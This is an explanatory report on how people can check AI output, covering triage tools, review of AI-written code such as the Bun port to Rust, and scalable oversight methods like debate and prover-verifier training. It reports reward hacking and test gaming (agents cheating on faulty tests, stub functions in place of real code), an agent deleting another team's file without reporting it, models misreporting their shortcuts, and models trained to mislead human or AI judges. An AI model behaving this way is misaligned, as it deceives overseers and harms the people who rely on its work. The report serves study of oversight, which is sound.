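Even reviews of use outside the laboratory are hard to interpret. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that the tools underrated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases, depending on the study, though the study with the lowest rate may have used a stricter definition. It is encouraging that no study reported a serious harm due to AI triage. But in one study, 53% of the patients whom the AI directed to emergency care didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours, and without knowing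 what happened to them, nobody can tell how many of those recommendations were right.

A good record for one AI doesn't transfer to another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested AIs on respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated 8 and Grok 4.1 underrated 11.

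### The patient in front of the nurse

In the example with 1,000 patients, a cleared patient has a 1 in 442 chance of being an emergency. Like any error rate, this figure doesn't show which patient was wrongly cleared, and it may not apply to the patient in front of the nurse. The tool could catch 90% of emergencies overall but miss 30% of the unusual ones. For example, if 16 of the 20 emergencies are typical and it catches 95% of those, and it catches 70% of the four unusual ones, it still catches 18 of the 20 on average.

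Results for subgroups help if the nurse knows which group the patient belongs to. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking "Were patients like mine studied?" But the detail that matters may be one nobody thought to group patients by. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger, the banner appeared in none of the 16. An average across both sets would show the banner appearing half the time and hide the effect of adding the laboratory results.

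The nurse can see the patient, so she has information that the record lacks. The most useful explanation in the time available is probably a short list of the inputs behind the score, with missing or outdated ones marked. If the screen shows a normal breathing rate and the patient is gasping, the score is unreliable, however accurate the tool usually is. A ten-second comparison for each of the 884 cleared patients would take about 2.5 hours, compared with 44 for a full check. The comparison would catch only errors that come from bad inputs. If the tool had the right measurements but weighed them badly, as ChatGPT Health apparently did with the asthma patient, the nurse would have to recognise the danger herself.

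### Drift and unfamiliar patients

A tool's record can become misleading even if its software stays the same. If the tool moved to a hospital where 50 in 1,000 patients have an emergency instead of 20, and kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would miss five of those 50. The chance that a cleared patient has an emergency would rise from 1 in 442 to 1 in 172.

Sensitivity and specificity may also change from one setting to another. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites research from Lebanon in which AI triage systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, languages and ways of describing illness. This complicates an argument in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* that explanations matter more in poorer countries, where clinicians often can't order a test to confirm the AI's answer. The system record is likely to be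 weaker there too, so clinicians need an explanation more but have fewer ways to test it.

Medical practice also changes. The COVID-19 model's developers found that doctors ordered far more D-dimer tests, which look for signs of blood clots, in April 2020 than in early March. If doctors first order a test only for patients who worry them, a model can learn to treat the order itself as a bad sign. Once everyone gets the test, the order no longer distinguishes those patients from the rest.

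Chatbot developers also replace their software. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of Gemini Pro and found that the newer one's overall accuracy was 25 percentage points higher, but its recognition rate for emergencies was 3.6 points lower. The drop is one case in 28 and may be chance, but it shows why higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee better results on the cases that matter most.

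Regulators may come to rely more on monitoring medical devices after they go on sale. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

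Monitoring works slowly when errors are rare. If the triage tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss four emergencies per 1,000 patients instead of two. The number of flags would barely change, from 116 to 114, so staff would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem. Even if a hospital traced every cleared patient and found four missed emergencies, it couldn't be sure the tool had got worse, because an unchanged tool would miss at least four about 13% of the time. The hospital would need data on several thousand patients to be confident, and the tool would keep missing emergencies in the meantime.

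## How much explanation does AI-written code need at review?

Code is easier to check than triage scores and damages models because a programmer can run it before accepting it. In most software projects, one programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and another reviews it before merging it into the main version. Automatic checks cover part of the review, and how much explanation the reviewer needs depends on what they don't cover.

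### Five checks and what gets past them

Suppose an AI writes a function to sort a list of prices from lowest to highest. The table lists five checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a faulty version of the function that could pass it.

| Check | What a pass shows | A faulty version that could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiling (translating the code into a form the computer can run) | The code is a valid program | It returns the number of prices instead of a list |
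| Type checks | Every operation gets the right kind of value | It returns the list unsorted |
| Tests | The code gives the expected result in the cases someone wrote down | It contains the answers to the tests and sorts nothing |
| Human reading | A person found no fault | It compares prices as text, so $100 comes before $20 |
| Formal proof that the output is in ascending order | The statement is true for every possible list | It always returns an empty list |

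The order is approximate. A tired reader can miss a fault that a one-line test would catch, and no test shows whether the next programmer can understand the code.

Software runs every check in the table except human reading, so the reviewer gets those results with little effort. An explanation of how the AI came up with the function adds nothing to them. The reviewer still has to decide whether the tests cover the right cases and whether the proof proves the right thing. The empty list is a small example of the problem Cook found in the drone software, where the proof rested on unrealistic assumptions. The empty-list gap is easy to fix by also requiring the output to contain exactly the prices that went in, but someone has to notice it first.

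### A line that disappeared from the finished program

Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a bug that came from translating a single line. Simplified, the two versions look like this:

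```
Zig:   assert(add(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add(file) == expected)
```

The line adds a file to the records that let a web page update while a developer edits it, and checks that the file landed in the expected position. In Zig, the code inside the brackets always runs, but in Rust it runs only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. The Rust compiler drops the whole line from release builds, the ones users get, so Bun stopped adding the file and live updating broke in some projects. The Rust line had compiled, and the port had passed Bun's entire test suite.

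Any of three short explanations could have helped a reviewer catch this. One is a statement of intent, such as "add the file, then check its position." A reviewer who knew how `debug_assert!` works would then see that the call that adds the file must not go inside it, but one who didn't would probably approve the line, since it does appear to add the file.

A stated assumption would help more people. If the AI had written "this assumes that `debug_assert!` runs its contents in every build," anyone could have looked that up in a minute and found it false. But an AI that knew to write that sentence would probably not have made the mistake. Asking for assumptions in bulk is more realistic. Before the port, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. When a guide like that pairs a Zig assertion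 with its Rust replacement, one lookup covers every line that uses the replacement.

A new test would expose the fault even to a reviewer who knew no Rust. It would run a release build, edit a file and check that the page updates. It would also catch the bug if it came back. But someone has to think of the right case, and this bug appeared only in certain projects that used React, a library for building web pages.

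The assumption is the easiest of the three to check, and the test lasts longest. A fuller account of the AI's reasoning might have made things worse, because it would have stressed how closely the Rust line follows the Zig line.

### What people checked in the Bun port

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The port added just over a million lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. At an assumed pace of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them all, which is roughly a working year. Sumner therefore had to decide which parts of the checking to leave to machines. (Anthropic owns Bun, so he was also reporting on his employer's product.)

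The test suite was the main check on the code. On Linux it had about 60,600 tests, which made 1.39 million checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without changes, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Two more copies of Claude, instructed to find faults, reviewed every change by looking at the code without the first copy's reasoning. In one case a reviewer noticed that the program would free memory while a library was still using it, a mistake that had compiled without errors.

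Sumner read the translation guide and, in his words, "a lot of the code", comparing the old and new versions side by side. He also read the output of the AI workflows and tried some commands by hand. Most of his effort went into checking whether the reviewers were catching real discrepancies and confirming that the tests were really running.

When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and a few hours later both habits had stopped. In this case, a reviewer could treat a long explanation as a sign of bad code without reading it.

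Unlike most new code, the port also had an older version that people already trusted, so anyone who knew the Zig code could compare the Rust with it. *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) recommends the same approach for AI products in general. In one of its examples, a tool that writes lesson plans starts from a plan that schools already use and gives a reason for each edit, so a teacher has to judge two edits instead of a whole plan.

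Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), or about one for every 41,000 lines of Rust. Bun's team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has fallen out with Sumner. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the test suite had missed plenty of bugs in the Zig code, so passing it doesn't show that a million unreviewed lines of Rust are correct. "Unreviewed" is an overstatement, but he is right about the tests. Sumner wasn't relying on them for everything, though. Many of the old bugs were memory errors that the Rust compiler rejects automatically, except in the roughly 4% of the code in "unsafe" blocks, where it allows riskier operations. Sumner did depend heavily on the tests for other kinds of faults, and they missed the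 vanishing line.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust port since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released program. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. Since nobody has read all the code, this record of use is an important part of the case for trusting it, though it can't rule out rare faults. To look for those, Bun's team ran its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) on 100 billion automatically generated inputs and made about 15 fixes as a result.

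### Would maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

A project may not want a change even if it passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI fixes reported bugs in open-source projects and the projects' own tests grade the result. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to daily.dev's summary of the study.

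Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR mixed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted in with the AI ones. After adjusting for how often maintainers rejected the human-written changes, METR found that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not be merged. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and some broke other code. The Decoder reports that many had functional errors, where the AI got the tests to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

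The figure of one half is out of date, because the AI agents in the study were from mid-2024 to late 2025 and better models presumably satisfy maintainers more often. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and METR doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability, partly because of flaws in the tests.

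The reasons for rejection suggest which explanations would save maintainers time. The AI can show that a change fixes the underlying problem by stating the cause of the bug and supplying a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A maintainer can run that test in seconds and then judge whether it captures the bug. The AI can show that the change doesn't break other code by listing the places that use the function it altered. Badly written code needs little explanation, because an experienced maintainer can see the problem by reading it.

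### The price of demanding a program

Asking for something checkable can make the AI's work worse. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured this on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash either gave the final grid directly or wrote a program that carried out the rule. The researchers could check a program by running it on the example pairs, but they had no such test for a grid given directly.

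The model solved 93 of the 120 tasks with bare answers, while the best method using programs solved 68. The bare-answer method made more calls to the model, about 17 per task, but that doesn't explain the gap. When limited to one attempt at each grid, it still scored 63.8 tasks, compared with 41.8 for a single program per task, counting partial credit for puzzles with several grids. Seven tasks were solved only by programs and 28 only by bare answers.

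The researchers found a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 tasks but solved at most 68, so on at least 38 tasks such a program failed the hidden test. In one puzzle, the rule is to turn every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue. A program that recoloured every yellow cluster of five squares would give the same results on any examples where all those clusters were plus-shaped.

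Code that passes its tests can go wrong in this way, with the example pairs acting as the tests. Programs that failed an example almost never got the hidden test right, so a failure was a good reason to discard a program. Passing every example was much weaker evidence that a program was correct, because even the best method solved only 64% of the tasks for which there was a program that fit the examples.

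The programs offset some of the extra computation they required. ARC allows two attempts, so the researchers could stop calling the model once they had two programs that fitted every example and gave different answers for the new grid. The bare-answer method gives no such signal for when to stop. With a budget of 16 calls per task, stopping this way saved 38% of the calls when the model wrote one program after another, and 49% when an automatic search also altered and recombined the programs. Stopping at the first program that fitted saved 73% but solved about ten fewer tasks.

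These savings are relative to the program method's own budget. Even after saving 49%, the search used about eight calls per task to score 66.9, while bare answers scored 63.8 with 1.4 calls. Early stopping reduced the extra calls needed to produce an explanation but did not eliminate them.

The drop in score was larger with a stronger model. With eight attempts each, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 110.2 with bare answers, 73.0 with programs in ordinary Python, and 67.0 when it had to use the researchers' vocabulary of 91 functions, which is easier for people to audit. The puzzles are public, so either model may have seen some in training, which could have inflated the scores.

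Requiring a program raised the chance of an error, *p* in the earlier cost model, from 22.5% to 43.3%. The same proportional increase would raise *p* for the damages workbook from 20% to about 39%, well above the roughly 29% at which the workbook stops being worthwhile. Nobody knows whether damages models behave like grid puzzles, but the result is a good reason to measure how a format affects accuracy before requiring it.

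Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention a compromise they didn't test, in which the model commits to an answer and then writes a program to explain it. This wouldn't affect the answer's accuracy, and it would still give the reader something to run. If the program failed on the examples or produced a different answer, the reader would know to look more closely. The compromise seems worth trying before accepting a loss of 25 tasks.

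The paper's other experiment shows a benefit of readable code that is largely separate from checking one answer. While rewriting a published decoder, which corrects errors in quantum computers, in a readable form, the researchers found a setting that the standard software package doesn't offer. In a fast version of the decoder, the setting cut the error rate from about 48% to 5% for 4% more work in the stage it affects. The package's recommended version uses a slower method to avoid this problem and is more accurate, so the setting is a useful trade-off, not a bug fix.

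Asking for a formal proof demands more than asking for a program, but AI can increasingly write such proofs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite a project that used hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, to do this. The whole Bun port used about 6.6 billion, not counting text that the model reread from a cache. Using that many tokens on proofs could make sense for a payment system, but hardly for the layout of a web page.

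### When the AI games the tests

A passing test is weaker evidence if the AI wrote the code only to satisfy the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a sorting function might contain the test answers instead of code that sorts.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the faulty test. A reviewer who saw every test pass should therefore have concluded that the agent had cheated.

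When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. When the instructions didn't say this and the record was empty, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. So a manager who tells agents that passing the tests is enough makes each pass less informative.

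Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, because the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected".

Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating, the number fell to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. The warning was much less effective once the cheat had been recorded as accepted.

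Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Such a report saves a maintainer from having to work out why correct code keeps failing, and the maintainer can confirm it by reading one test.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

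A maintainer can use these cheating rates to decide how closely to read a model's code, though they carry over only roughly from one setting to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives its rate in Gray Swan's tests as 4.1%.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute asked models about banned shortcuts they had taken, the models called the shortcuts wrong less than half the time. Two easier precautions don't rely on the agent's honesty. A maintainer can look at a list of every test the agent changed, and run a few tests the agent never saw, which will catch a function that only contains the answers to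 the visible tests.

### When checking limits output

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that checking now limits how much companies can gain from AI. Murray summarises their paper in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. AI has made work cheap to produce, but judging it still takes people with time and experience. Competition pushes companies to release work that nobody has fully checked, and the risks build up unnoticed. The economists call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. They also worry that as AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will get the experience they need to check its work.

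Suppose a maintainer has 20 hours a week for reviews, each review takes an hour, and half of the changes are good enough to merge. The maintainer merges 10 changes a week, and an AI that writes code twice as fast only makes the queue longer. If better explanations cut each review to 40 minutes, the maintainer can review 30 changes and merge 15. If reviews still took an hour, a better AI would have to raise the share of acceptable changes from 50% to 75% to achieve the same gain.

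The economists argue that AI's output is outgrowing people's capacity to check it, and cite the rise in SWE-bench scores from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. METR's result suggests that such scores overstate how much usable code AI produces. If anything, this supports the economists' argument, because it took experienced maintainers to tell which changes were usable.

The Bun port is a partial counterexample, because one engineer merged a million lines far faster than anyone could have read them. He could do this because he had an old version to compare with and tests already used on the Zig code. A new feature has no old version, and someone still has to write its tests. If the same AI writes both the feature and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. The economists' argument therefore applies more to new features than to ports.

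For new features, the most useful explanation is one that a reviewer can test within the time a review normally takes. Husain advises that AI products show their sources and assumptions and list whatever the AI could not verify. Some coding agents record a short video of their interface changes, so the reviewer can see that a new button works without having to install anything. However, the video can miss security flaws, such as the button also sending the user's password to the wrong place.

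How much explanation a reviewer needs depends on the change. A corrected spelling in a help page needs none. For a bug fix, the reviewer needs the cause of the bug and a test that failed before the fix. A change to how a program stores passwords should also come with its security assumptions, written so that the reviewer can look each one up. Someone should read every line of that change, even if all the tests pass.

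## What happens when no human can check the output unaided?

Some outputs are too long or too difficult for anyone to check in the time available, however good the accompanying explanation. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods use more AI. For example, a second model might help the reader catch more errors by pointing out flaws they would have missed, or reduce the work of checking by narrowing a long argument down to one step.

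A critique can greatly help a reader who has only an hour to check a solution, because it may contain the result of a computation that would have taken the reader years. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a critique can't add information about whether the solution is correct, because the problem and the solution already determine that. A reader with unlimited time would therefore gain nothing from it.

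Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* sets out Paul Christiano's early version of the idea. He suggested calling an action good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. An AI trained to produce compelling explanations would write the explanation. Christiano saw that this would be a problem, because people would have to tell good actions from bad ones using explanations chosen for being compelling, whether or not they were honest.

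One proposal is to study the problem with human experts first. For example, physicists who don't care about the truth might advise an undergraduate who is trying to predict the result of a new experiment. The undergraduate can't follow the physics but can decide what to reward. In one simple arrangement, the undergraduate asks one physicist for a recommendation, asks another to argue against it, and rewards whoever is more persuasive.

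### Debate and the 1,024 invoices

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for training AI in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because Alice and Bob raise only the points they expect to decide the matter.

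Debate can narrow a dispute over a long calculation to a single step. Suppose Alice adds up 1,024 invoices and Bob says her total is wrong. Alice has to state her running total after invoice 512. If Bob disputes that figure, the alleged error is in the first half, and if he accepts it, the alleged error is in the second. Alice then states her running total at the midpoint of the disputed half, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the number of additions in dispute, so only one is left after ten rounds.

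After ten rounds, Alice and Bob agree on the total before one particular invoice and disagree on the total after it. The judge does that one addition and knows who was wrong. If Bob made up the error, he ends up disputing a correct addition and loses. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still check only one step.

Irving and colleagues say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small test, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. But the agents couldn't lie about a pixel, and most arguments contain statements that the judge can't confirm so easily.

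### When neither side can find the flaw

The invoice debate works because Bob can redo the additions and see where Alice went wrong. But when Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

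Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice claims it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Bob knows at least one of these is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. Suppose Alice keeps splitting until there are 1,024 ranges and only one contains a factor. If Bob guesses at each split, he will reach that range in about one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

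Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. A dishonest debater starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several reasonable-sounding false premises to build on.

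Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew up two in which less than half of the argument already had around 30 parts, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single part to favour the honest side. So the judge can't simply distrust every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake.

### What the theorems prove

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Alice can't use the RSA-2048 trick here,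 because the search for the factors would take far too long to write out.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a debate about a calculation made of 1,024 simple yes-or-no operations by reading just 13 bits. Ten bits identify the operation that one debater disputes, and three give its two inputs and its output. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

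However, an AI may reach an answer through shortcuts that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can follow may be too long for the AI to write. If Alice takes 1,000 steps and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one, the full argument has a million steps. Alice could instead write her own 1,000 steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But Bob would have to know which of the 1,000 is wrong, so the obfuscated arguments problem comes back.

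*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Bob doesn't have to know whether they are true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

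In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each half a 50% chance of containing the factor, each quarter 25%, and so on, until after ten splits each range has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will almost certainly pick a range without it. Bob's estimate for that range is off by only 1/1,024, so Alice earns almost nothing for an argument that would have won an ordinary debate.

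According to the theorem, for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who does well on average without using much more computation than she does. This holds only if Alice makes a few subclaims at a time, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The other part says that an honest Alice can win, and it needs stronger assumptions. She has to be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument has to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed. (Their first version defined stability wrongly, which broke the main theorem. A revision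 from July 2026 corrects it.)

The invoice total is far less stable, because a single wrong addition makes it wrong. With ten splits into halves, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/2,048. To keep a dishonest Alice's payoff below that, Bob would need estimates so precise that, by the theorem's bound, writing out all 1,024 additions would be less work. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. When an honest argument is unstable, the judge rejects it, which is safe but loses a correct answer.

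Most people see one model's answer, not a debate between models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method that uses a single model and accepts its answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 10% regardless of what happened in earlier checks, a false claim has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing three checks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also studies proofs by one model that involve human judgement. Both approaches still need checks that someone can carry out.

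### How people judge debates

Human judges don't check steps as reliably as the theorems assume, so researchers have tested how well they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Before the debate, 41.3% picked the correct one of two statements, and afterwards 57.6% did. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

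The improvement is probably real (p = 0.028), but 57.6% accuracy isn't much better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, which is too few to rule out guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3% to 79.0%. Both models were right far more often before the debate than people were after it, so they were not weak judges on these questions. The result is therefore little evidence of how a judge with no knowledge of the subject would perform.

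Debaters can also win votes with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to decide who was guilty in detective stories after reading two AIs' arguments. In most of the debates, one side's arguments used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an anchor (an early framing for the judge to fix on). On average, this moved 8.6% of verdicts towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the culprit.

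Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of a typical debating trick. But training a model to win debates would select for tricks in the same way, over many more attempts. The study never let both sides use the tricks, so it can't show whether they would cancel out.

### AI critics

A critic is a simpler form of help than a debate. One model answers and another looks for faults, as in Leike's proposal for finding bugs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that critics given no further training helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

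A weak judge may also struggle to follow a debate between models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse. The comparison used only one pair of models. Models that cooperate can also agree on the same mistake, which weakens the method as a safeguard.

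Critics that check each step can miss errors in the approach. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges looked for solutions that used a shortcut to reach the answer to a science problem. For example, a model might find a root by repeated bisection when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step of the bisection is correct, so a step checker finds no error. Only about 42% of the solutions that such a checker flagged were shortcuts.

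### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train the model that writes the answer, so that its answers are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a smaller model could check. The larger model, the prover, earned the highest reward for convincing the smaller model, the verifier, with a correct solution when it played a "helpful" role and with a wrong one when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trained on solutions from both roles and learned to tell them apart.

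As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This is encouraging because the prover was trained only on the smaller model's judgments, not on people's. But the same training made people worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws became more subtle. Legible writing that helps an honest model show its work also helps a dishonest one hide a mistake.

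A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions difficult to evaluate. The prover-verifier model, whose solutions were more legible, was less accurate than that model but more accurate than the starting model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. In the cost model, prover-verifier training raises the catch rate but gives up some of the possible reduction in *p*, the chance of an error, much as requiring a program did for the grid puzzles. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where people can't check the output.

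### Explanations trained to win approval

The greatest danger in all these methods is that an AI learns to persuade whoever checks its work. Suppose the expert's workbook in the damages example came from an AI trained on accountants' approval. If the training made errors harder to spot and the catch rate fell from 90% to below 83%, redoing the analysis would be cheaper than checking the workbook. The workbook might look better than before, and the accountants would have no reason to suspect they were missing more errors.

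In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. When the reward was an imperfect measure of quality, models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, the models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

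People's approval was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Models trained on that approval made convincing mistakes, and people hesitated to accept right answers from models trained only on correctness.

Later work has measured how far the catch rate can fall when the judge is an AI. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) to write maths solutions that a larger model, acting as the judge, would accept as correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer.

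| Size of judge (parameters) | Wrong answers caught, before training | Wrong answers caught, late in training | Model's accuracy, before | Model's accuracy, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 55% | 1% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 74% | 14% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 84% | 53% | 33% | 33% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32%, so even that training didn't teach it much maths. But only training for the judges' approval made it worse. Most of the mistakes the judges accepted were fluently written. A slightly larger model that Wang trained in the same way correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Even the largest judge in the table accepted this solution.

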